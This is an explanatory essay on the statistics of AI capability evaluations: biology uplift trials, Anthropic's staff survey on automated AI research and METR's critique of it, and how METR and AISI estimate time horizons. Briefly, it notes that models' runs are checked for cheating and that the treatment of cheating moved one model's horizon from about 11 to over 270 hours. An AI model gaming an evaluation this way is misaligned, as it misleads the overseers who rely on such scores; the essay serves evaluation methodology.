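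The floor effect matters more when uplift is measured as a ratio than as a difference in percentage points. A limit of seven percentage points is useful for estimating what share of novices could do the work. But if very few would-be attackers can succeed today, the ratio matters more, and the trial can't exclude a doubling of the number who can.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it on biology tasks done at a computer (interval 2.63 to 6.87). That interval lies just above Hong and colleagues' pooled one, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the two estimates. The difference between practical work and computer work probably explains much of it. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps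 because people learn manual techniques better by watching them. Participants' skill with AI may matter too. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often beat the novices they were helping, and 40% of the AI users in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image for a model to inspect.

A third reading is that the result is out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, and participants could use it only for the last few weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, because both the models and people's skill in using them will improve. Newer models score much higher on benchmarks, but the experts who forecast this trial had already relied on strong scores and been wrong. The result should therefore have little weight as evidence for or against the safety of a model released in late 2026. It is more useful as a baseline for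 a new trial.

### Why the trials stay small

A repeat trial of the same size might miss a real improvement. After seeing the result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of people with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If they are right about 2030, a trial with 153 people would detect the improvement only about one time in six. A trial would need about 280 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

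The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant, according to a post for METR (2026) by Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors. A trial with 560 people would cost less than the roughly $7 million this rate implies, because most of the costs are fixed, and even $7 million is small for a large AI company. Righetti considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since the original trial took four people more than a year. Laboratory time is also scarce. Each participant had 156 hours of sessions, so 560 people would need about 87,000 hours of supervised laboratory time.

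Pilots avoid most of these costs but can't measure an effect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) compared novices using ChatGPT o1 and the internet with novices using the internet alone. According to Hong and colleagues, earlier laboratory studies like this one had at most ten participants. With five people per group, the AI group needs at least four more successes than the other group for a one-sided test to reach significance. The pilot was too small to give statistically significant results, but the paper argues that watching how people use AI in a laboratory has value beyond testing a hypothesis. Observation can show, for example, where a novice follows bad advice.

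Secrecy and safety limit the size and realism of the trials. A developer that removes a model's safeguards for a weapons-planning trial has to trust everyone who uses the model. Anthropic withholds some of its thresholds and results for biological and other weapons tests because they are sensitive, which makes it harder for outsiders to repeat a trial or combine its results with others. Hong and colleagues could publish in detail partly because they used safe materials and split the work into separate tasks, but this meant that no participant had to complete a whole project.

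Timing may be the hardest constraint. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and companies launched four new leading models while the laboratory trial was running. Righetti therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the faster benchmark tests used for each release still predict what people can do. If a trial found a dangerous uplift, the developer could tighten the safeguards on a model it had already released, but only if it still controlled the model. A company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, can't undo the release when a trial finishes six months later.

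## Anthropic's staff survey on automated AI research

Uplift trials are too slow for most release decisions, and some capabilities have no good trial. One is the ability to do AI research, which could speed up the development of more capable models. In February 2026, Anthropic judged whether Claude Opus 4.6 had this ability mainly by surveying 16 of its own staff. Five initially said the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or probably could within three months. Anthropic contacted those five again and then reported the result as 0 of 16.

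### Why Anthropic turned to a survey

At the time, Anthropic's policy included a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. To rule this out, Anthropic had built automated tests based on the skills such a researcher needs. A clear failure on these tests would show that the model could not do the job.

By the time of Opus 4.6, most of these tests were saturated, meaning the model scored too well for the results to rule anything out. Opus 4.6 made a program for training a small language model run 34 times faster, and a fourfold speedup was enough to match an expert. It scored 0.612 on a suite of scaled-down research projects, where a score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic confidently rule the ability out. It still fell short on a few tests. In one, it had to write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming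 language, and the compiler passed 66% of the complex cases, below the required 90%.

Good scores on short tasks don't show that a model can do a researcher's job, which includes weeks of loosely defined work. Anthropic's staff were already using the model for real research, so it was reasonable to ask them whether it could do that job.

Anthropic had surveyed its staff before, in more narrowly chosen groups. In 2025 it asked seven researchers about Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later that year it asked 18 staff, mostly heavy users of its coding tool, about Claude Opus 4.5. According to a LessWrong post by wunan, the heavy users' median estimate was that the model doubled their productivity, and their mean estimate was that it more than tripled it. The post quotes the researcher Hjalmar Wijk, who suspected that the estimates were inflated but pointed out that, taken at face value, they exceeded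 what the most aggressive forecasts had assumed.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic recruited more widely, including people in infrastructure and maintenance. It reasoned that heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate, although people who rarely use a model can't judge it well. The median estimate was again a doubling, but the mean fell to about two and a half times. The lower mean isn't evidence that the newer model helped less, because the two surveys asked different kinds of people.

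A single answer can also shift the mean substantially in such a small group. The highest estimate was a gain of 700%. If all 16 people answered and only one gave that figure, leaving it out would cut the mean gain from 152% to about 115%.

### From five of 16 to none

Anthropic asked staff whether Opus 4.6 had a better-than-even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

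Anthropic had good reason to question some of the five, because several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with their view of the model. Some doubted that it could handle a week-long task even with human help, and others said it had barely sped up their own work. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It describes no similar check on the 11 people who had given reassuring answers.

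The five were not obviously wrong, either. On a task that involved optimizing low-level code, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffold and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one. Anthropic took this as a sign that its tools were limiting the model's performance. Three months of work on scaffolding might remove that kind of limit.

The system card gives both the original answers and the follow-up, but its summary gives only the final count. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, called the risk from automated research "very low" and said the model was far from able to fully automate the research process. But the system card had described the case for ruling out the threshold as weaker than for any earlier model and said the remaining margin was unclear. The two documents don't use quite the same threshold, since automating a whole field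 of research is harder than replacing one junior employee, but both relied on the survey.

Anthropic had not decided in advance how many positive answers would indicate that the model had crossed the threshold. It said only that it would expect many, across most areas of the company, if a model had crossed it. Five of 16 arguably falls short of that, so Anthropic could have published the first answers as its result and still defended the same conclusion. Without a rule set beforehand, it had the same freedom that makes unplanned analyses unreliable in psychology.

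The count had little effect on the safeguards. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic would have had to apply a certain level of security, which it already did, and make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic prepared such a report anyway because it was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold.

### What METR found

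Between March and April 2026, METR reviewed the risk report's section on automated research, with access to the survey questions, summaries of the follow-up conversations and other unpublished material. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR rated each problem it found as minor, significant or critical, where a significant problem adds real uncertainty without overturning the report's main conclusion.

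| Problem | METR's rating | METR's suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer covered every probability below 50% | Significant | Add an option such as "below 1%", or accept any percentage |
| Staff may misjudge how AI affects their work | Significant | Track other evidence, such as spending on research and gains in algorithmic efficiency |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant | Report the answer as missing |
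| The title and wording suggested a reassuring answer | Minor | Use neutral wording |
| Anthropic followed up only the alarming answers | Minor | – |
| Only 16 people responded | Minor | Survey more people, and say how long they had used the model |

The missing answer was from one of the five. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but the person never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, four of them after a follow-up, and one gave no direct answer.

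METR wrote two versions of its review. The original, which METR (2026) recommends to readers, covers the risk report as Anthropic first published it. The updated version assumes two revisions that METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic would disclose the missing answer and describe the scaffolding improvements as "modest", as the survey question had. Leaving out that word had slightly overstated the result.

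The answer options seem to be the most damaging problem. If all 16 respondents had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could soon replace a junior researcher, they would all have chosen "unlikely" and Anthropic would have reported 0 of 16, even though a 40% chance is far from a very low risk. METR's suggested option of "below 1%" would have separated people who thought the idea absurd from people who thought it less likely than not.

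The framing may have pushed answers the same way. Anthropic told staff at the start of the survey that it was one of the company's main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR did not object to stating the survey's purpose, but thought the table's wording could lead people to understate what the model could do.

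METR's doubts about self-assessment come from its own experiments. METR (2026) reports that open-source developers in early 2025 took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI (interval 2% to 39%), although such developers tend to believe that AI speeds them up. When some of the same people took part in a later study, AI appeared to cut the time by 18%, but the interval ran from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, because the study lost some of the developers and tasks that benefited most. These results don't show whether Anthropic's staff overrated or underrated the model. Staff would overrate it if they overestimated their own speedup, but might underrate it if they had not yet learned to use it well. METR was especially sceptical that people could judge the upper limit of a model's abilities after using it only briefly.

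METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model, including time horizon estimates, and on the absence of credible reports that the model had automated any important field of research after months of public use. Anthropic's unpublished examples of the model's mistakes also helped persuade METR. METR says it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the published risk report alone.

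Some of that outside evidence existed only after months of public use, so it could not have informed the release. METR's review came out in May and did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, the more capable model that Anthropic had announced by then. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but removed nothing from it.

### Rechecking only the alarming answers

METR found no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five people, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. Selective follow-up can still bias a result, even when every conversation is fair and everyone answers honestly.

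Suppose 16 people take a survey, and on careful reflection eight of them think a model meets the threshold and eight think it doesn't. If a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer, two people who believe "yes" say "no", and two who believe "no" say "yes". The errors cancel, so the survey still records the correct total of eight positive answers.

The company then talks to the eight people who said "yes". Six confirm their answer and two correct it to "no". Nobody talks to the two people who said "no" by mistake, so their errors remain.

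| | Correct "yes" answers | Mistaken "yes" answers | Total reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| After rechecking only the "yes" answers | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| After rechecking everyone | 8 | 0 | 8 |

Each correction made the data more accurate, but the total became less accurate. Selective rechecking can only lower the count, because it removes false positives without correcting any false negatives.

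Checking only the positive answers doesn't always make the total less accurate. If nobody at Anthropic really thought that Opus 4.6 met the threshold, all the errors were false alarms, and checking the five positive answers was enough to find them. Anthropic's explanation that some people had pictured an easier threshold is consistent with this. But if a third of the respondents misunderstood the question or changed their minds on reflection, some of the other 11 may have too. If each of them had a 10% chance of having wrongly answered "unlikely", there was a 69% chance that at least one had. Anthropic could have found out by having short conversations with those 11 as well.

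Evaluators make a similar one-sided correction when they read transcripts of successful runs to look for cheating but never check whether a broken tool caused some failures. When they report a success rate or make a rule-out claim, they should also read at least a random sample of the failures.

### Why 0 of 16 is not a success rate

The exact method used earlier for failed runs gives an upper limit of 17% for 0 of 16, or 21% if the 5% risk of error is split between the two ends of the interval. For several reasons, neither figure means that there is at most about a one in five chance that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher.

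Unlike 16 failed runs, 16 opinions are not separate trials of what a model can do. At best, the interval describes the share of Anthropic's staff who would say that the model meets the threshold, which is different from the probability that it does. If every employee answered "no" because none of them had tried the best scaffold, the share would be 0% even though the model might still be able to do the job.

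The interval would not be reliable even for the share of staff. It assumes a random sample, but Anthropic chose people from particular channels and roles. It also assumes independent answers, but colleagues talk to each other, use the same tools and read the same internal reports. If the correlation between any two people's answers were 0.3, the 16 answers would be about as informative as three independent ones, and the upper limit would rise from 17% to about 63%.

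The follow-up also mattered more than random sampling error. The first answers, five of 16, give an interval from 11% to 59%, and the final answers give one from 0% to 21%. A reader who saw only the second interval would not know that a few conversations had moved the estimate by 31 percentage points. Anthropic would have conveyed the evidence better by publishing a table of first and final answers, with the missing one marked.

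### Later surveys and other evidence

Staff surveys continued after the review, and the reported productivity gain for Claude Mythos was fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that this figure can't be taken literally. Its author thinks that Anthropic employees who have considered the question carefully would put it closer to 1.5, meaning that AI helps as much as having everyone work one and a half times as fast. The post still calls for better surveys that also cover managers and company leaders, since their views are among the best available evidence on how much AI speeds up research. After running its own survey of AI users, METR (2026) similarly argues that people struggle to answer complicated numerical questions, but that surveys are cheap and can address questions that would otherwise be out of reach.

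The evidence gradually shifted from whether a model could replace a person to how fast AI research was moving. METR had raised the question of speed in its review of the February report. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could speed up enormously even though no researcher had been fully replaced. In July 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research scientists and engineers. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

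Outside assessors also received more information. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of the Anthropic team that tracks AI research ability. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. This evidence was broader than a poll of 16 people, but most of it still came from Anthropic, which could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

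Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a much deeper study that METR then carried out inside Anthropic. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it, holding about fifteen interviews and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmark scores into one scale. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

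This estimate also depends on analysts' choices. Under other reasonable choices it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 once the data included recent models that Anthropic had kept internal. METR reported how much its estimate varied with these choices, which Anthropic had not done for its survey. METR judged the rate to be about 2 overall, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

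METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On that assumption, about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 came from AI, and progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. Progress with AI would then have been about 1.6 times as fast as without it. That is compatible with Anthropic's statement in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is far stronger than the survey, but outsiders can check only part of it and have to trust METR's judgement for much of it. METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

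The results also led METR to question Anthropic's conclusions from the summer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

On November 10, five days after METR published both documents, Anthropic said in an amended stock market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold covers both observed and expected acceleration, and Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, had already read the evidence as showing that the threshold had been crossed.

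Acting on an expected acceleration is the more cautious rule, because a developer doesn't have to wait for proof. It also makes surveys like February's less important. In that survey, a model passed if staff thought it less likely than not to replace a junior colleague within three months. Under the new threshold, Anthropic had to act even though it had said in July that its latest model was not close to replacing its researchers.

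## Time horizons that rest on a few long tasks

METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because of its own estimates of the model's time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The model itself may finish much sooner.

Each estimate draws on hundreds of tasks and more than a thousand runs, but a strong model's horizon depends heavily on the longest tasks, of which there are few.

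### How METR estimates a horizon

METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from about a second of human work to less than 30 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is two hours for times of one and four hours. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR lacked usable timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

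METR then runs a model several times on each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives six runs as the current practice, after which reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating. A logistic curve, which falls smoothly from 100% towards zero as tasks get longer, summarises the results:

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success at a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply a β of about 0.6, so the model's 50% horizon of 12 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

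METR calculates the confidence interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks. The bootstrap draws families at random, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and runs within those tasks. It fits a new curve to each simulated dataset, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
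|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.0 hours | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The first five rows come from the January 2026 release of the current suite, which METR (2026) calls Time Horizon 1.1. The last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The upper limit is about four times the lower one for GPT-4 and more than twelve times for Opus 4.6. Cotra attributes the wide range for Opus 4.6 to a nearly saturated benchmark. The suite has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them.

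Stronger models have since made the problem worse. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities in the rest of its title as "getting harder to measure".

### AISI's six longest hacking tasks

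AISI estimates time horizons for hacking using self-contained tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or exploiting a flaw in a website. It uses an 80% success threshold and stops each run at 2.5 million tokens, as it does for its other short tasks. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

For its May 2026 results, AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, the longest took 12 hours, and few people had been timed on any of the six. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, while GPT-5.5 sometimes failed one of them.

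A perfect score on six tasks is weak evidence of how far a model's ability extends. Suppose each task takes an expert ten hours. If the model's 80% horizon were ten hours, it would solve all six 26% of the time (0.8⁶). If its 80% horizon were 100 hours and its success rate followed the logistic curve with β = 1, it would solve all six 86% of the time. The perfect score is therefore only about three times as likely under a horizon ten times as long. Shorter tasks help to estimate the shape of the curve, but they can't show where a model starts to fail if it rarely fails any of the tasks.

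AISI's bootstrap reflects some of this uncertainty in its wide upper limits, but its lower limit may be too high. Mythos Preview never failed a long task, so no resampled dataset can contain such a failure, although a different set of six tasks might have included one that the model couldn't do.

Removing the token cap would not help. When AISI did so, success rates became too high for it to calculate horizons. With the cap, the horizon is acceptable for tracking a trend but a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could do.

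### Why more runs do not make up for missing tasks

Evaluators can rerun a model overnight, whereas a new ten-hour task takes a great deal of work to design and time. It is tempting to run the existing tasks more often instead. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that shows how little this can achieve. If evaluators draw *n* tasks at random from a large population of similar tasks and run each one *K* times, the variance of the average score is

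(Var(*x*) + E[σ²]/*K*)/*n*

The first term, Var(*x*), measures how much the true success rate *x* varies between tasks. The second, E[σ²], is the average variance due to luck in a single run of a given task. Running each task more times shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both.

METR's results suggest realistic values. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks have a 50% success rate, the average across all tasks is 50%, Var(*x*) is 1/6 and E[σ²] is 1/12. With six tasks and ten runs each, the variance is

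(1/6 + 1/120)/6 ≈ 0.029

The standard error, the typical size of the error in the average, is the square root of this, or about 17 percentage points.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 tasks, 1 run each | 6 | 20.4 points |
| 6 tasks, 10 runs each | 60 | 17.1 points |
| 6 tasks, 100 runs each | 600 | 16.7 points |
| 12 tasks, 5 runs each | 60 | 12.4 points |
| 60 tasks, 1 run each | 60 | 6.5 points |

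Increasing the number of runs on the same six tasks from 60 to 600 reduces the error by less than half a point, while spreading the original 60 runs over 60 tasks reduces it by more than 10 points.

METR's change of task suite shows the same thing with real data. When Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. Runs were never scarce. The public data for the new suite, which *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reanalyses, contain 24,008 runs across all models but only 228 tasks.

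Repeated runs are still useful. They separate tasks that a model solves reliably from those it solves by luck, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that, unlike a time horizon curve, they can identify how the risk of failure changes during a task. They also show how similar the results for one task are. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if runs were independent given the task's length, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%.

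### These six tasks, or tasks like them?

Suppose a model attempts six tasks ten times each and succeeds 10, 10, 5, 5, 0 and 0 times. Treating the 60 runs as independent would be the same mistake as pooling repeated runs of different hacking puzzles. It would give a success rate of 50%, with a standard error of 6.5 points and a 95% interval from 37% to 63%.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for results that come in related groups. The calculation starts with the ordinary variance and adds, for every pair of results in the same group, the product of their differences from the overall average. If a group's results tend to be high or low together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering by passage raised the standard error for an Anthropic model from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

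In the six-task example, clustering raises the standard error from 6.5 to 16.7 points. Even the larger figure is too small, because the method needs many groups to work well. The usual adjustments for having only six groups give an interval from 3% to 97%. That width is reasonable, because results on six such different tasks are weak evidence about the next one. When tasks come in families, as METR's do, the evaluator should cluster by family.

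Comparisons between two models are more precise if both attempt the same tasks, because a task that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Miller therefore recommends averaging the per-task differences in score. If the two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks, this halves the variance of the estimated difference. Six tasks may be enough to show that one model is better than another, even if they are too few to show how good either is.

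Hierarchical Bayesian models, like those used to pool the results of biology trials, are an alternative. AISI's *HiBayES* describes a software package that fits them to evaluation data, grouping runs within tasks and tasks within subject areas. AISI built it partly because a single complex task can cost hundreds of dollars to solve, which keeps samples small. The package can handle tasks that an AI model always or never solves. On GAIA, an AI agent benchmark with many such tasks, a version of the statistical model that allowed extra variation in success rates fitted better than one that didn't.

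Such a model still has to estimate how much tasks differ. With only six long tasks, that estimate will depend heavily on the prior or on the assumption that long tasks vary as much as short ones. The advantage is that evaluators have to state the assumption, and readers can see what happens when it changes.

All these methods require the evaluator to decide what the score should describe. NIST AI 800-3, a guide from the US standards agency that houses CAISI, separates two meanings of accuracy. As ExecutiveGov explains, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. In the example, the standard error for benchmark accuracy is only 3.7 points, because the six tasks stay the same and only luck can change the score. For generalized accuracy it is at least 16.7 points, so the naive estimate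 of 6.5 points is wrong for both.

The guide compares simple averages with generalized linear mixed models, a family of hierarchical models, on simulated data and on 22 leading language models across three benchmarks. It finds that the mixed models can measure uncertainty about generalized accuracy more efficiently. They also divide the variance into its sources, so an evaluator can decide whether to add runs or tasks.

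Benchmark accuracy is enough for checking whether an update has changed a model's performance on a fixed test, but a dangerous capability evaluation nearly always needs generalized accuracy, because attackers will not attempt the same six tasks that AISI used.

### One model, many horizons

The intervals cover random variation in tasks and runs under one method of analysis. METR has examined how much other methods would change its results, mostly for Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time. METR (2026) tried about a dozen curves, including one from survival analysis that Gus Hamilton had already fitted to METR's data. The 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across reasonable methods, and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.

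The standard curve is sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. Models occasionally fail a task that takes a person a few seconds or minutes. A steep logistic curve gives these failures almost no probability, so the fitted curve flattens to accommodate them and reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR demonstrated this by changing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

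METR also tested how well each curve predicted results on task families left out of the fitting. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted them best, which is a good reason to prefer it. This curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over eight hours, and Nguyen and Fithian use it as the baseline for their own statistical models.

Nguyen and Fithian go further and drop the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They find that difficulty for AI barely changes between tasks of two minutes and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves predicted unseen results better than the baseline on all 12 measures. For some models with horizons of a few minutes, their estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals.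 They also see no reason to expect a straight line for tasks longer than those in the current suite, so a future doubling of the horizon might represent a large advance or hardly any.

Other choices concern the tasks:

- Weighting. METR gives tasks from large families less weight, so that 20 similar tasks don't count as 20 separate pieces of evidence. Dropping this rule changes horizons by less than 10%.
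- Public tasks. About 15% of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them. Leaving them out cuts Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, but changes most other models' by only 5–10%.
- Human times. METR estimates that 80% of single timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four.

The drop for Opus 4.6 came almost entirely from a few machine learning tasks on which it did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR concludes that a handful of tasks can change a horizon substantially. *How to game the METR plot* had similarly criticised an earlier estimate because it relied on only 14 tasks in the relevant range of lengths, so one or two more successes could lengthen the horizon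 significantly.

Errors in the human times are harder to correct, and two attempts to do so moved horizon estimates in opposite directions. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably shorter than they appear, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. METR added more noise to the times, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizon without any noise. This cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, though METR's uncertainty range ran from no reduction to a 60% reduction. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) instead counted people who had tried a task and failed. METR leaves them out of its averages, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. Including them raised horizons by 28% to 47%.

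The choice of success threshold can change the conclusion more than anything except the treatment of cheating, which moved GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon from about 11 hours to more than 270. METR's alternative curves raise recent models' 80% horizons by as much as 100%. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues instead that the published 80% horizons are ten times too long, because unusually hard tasks lower a horizon more than easy ones raise it. The 80% horizon is more useful to a user who needs reliability, but it is harder to estimate. An attacker who can easily retry may care more about the 10% horizon, which for a strong model is far longer than the longest tasks in the suite.

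### The trend is steadier than the estimates

An error that changes every model's horizon by the same factor moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope, so it doesn't affect the doubling time (how long the best models' horizon takes to double). ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Some of METR's variations, such as correcting for noisy human times, lower the newest models' 50% horizons more than older models', so they would also make the trend less steep.

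AISI checked its own trend differently. Before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, it estimated that cyber horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model was responsible for the result. That matters when a trend line is based on so few points. But the check can't detect an error that affects all the models' results, such as a poor choice of long tasks.

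The starting date and the task suite make a much larger difference.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, from 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, from 2023, old suite | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| METR, from 2023, new suite | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR, from 2024, new suite | 89 days | 17 times |
| AISI, November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

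An analyst can alarm readers by fitting the trend from 2024 or calm them by fitting it from 2019. *METR Time Horizons* emphasises the recent pace, which it puts at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Starting in 2024 isn't necessarily biased, because progress may have accelerated, and an average since 2019 would then understate the current speed. But the later start leaves fewer AI models in the fit, and the analyst has usually seen the recent points before choosing it.

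METR disclosed that it had added, removed and revised tasks for the new suite without a rigid selection rule, and it thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty. With the new suite, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models make the trend steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 is shorter.

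The doubling time is the right number for a government planning how soon it needs better defences, but a developer checking a model against a threshold needs the time horizon itself. At METR's rate since 2023, an error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizon equals about five months of progress, which is longer than the gap between many releases.

### Running every reasonable analysis

METR's published variations allow a simple version of what psychologists call a multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every defensible combination of choices and report all the results. The table shows some of the combinations for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon. The "ceiling" curve caps predicted success rates at 99.5%, which makes it less sensitive to failures on easy tasks.

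| Tasks | Curve | Corrected for noisy human times? | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Standard | No | 12 hours |
| All | Same slope for every model | No | About 8 hours 20 minutes |
| All | Standard | Yes | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private only | Standard | No | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private only | Same slope for every model | No | About 5 hours 45 minutes |
| Private only | Standard | Yes | 5 hours 20 minutes |
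| Private only | Ceiling | Yes | 5 hours 9 minutes |

In response to concerns about its methods, METR says that reasonable alternatives generally give results within its intervals, and that the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the analysis does. Each change made alone does give a result within the interval, but combining three gives one just below the lower limit of 5.3 hours. Every alternative in the table is also below the headline figure of 12 hours, so that figure looks more like the top of a range than its middle. Counting failed human attempts, however, would raise the estimate.

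Readers can use such a table to check a particular claim. All seven analyses support the claim that Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of more than four hours, but only two support a horizon of more than eight hours, a full working day. A report that gave only the standard analysis would make the eight-hour claim look much safer than it was. Gelman and Loken worried that nobody can know which analysis a team would have chosen with different data, but this doesn't matter if every reasonable analysis gives the same answer.

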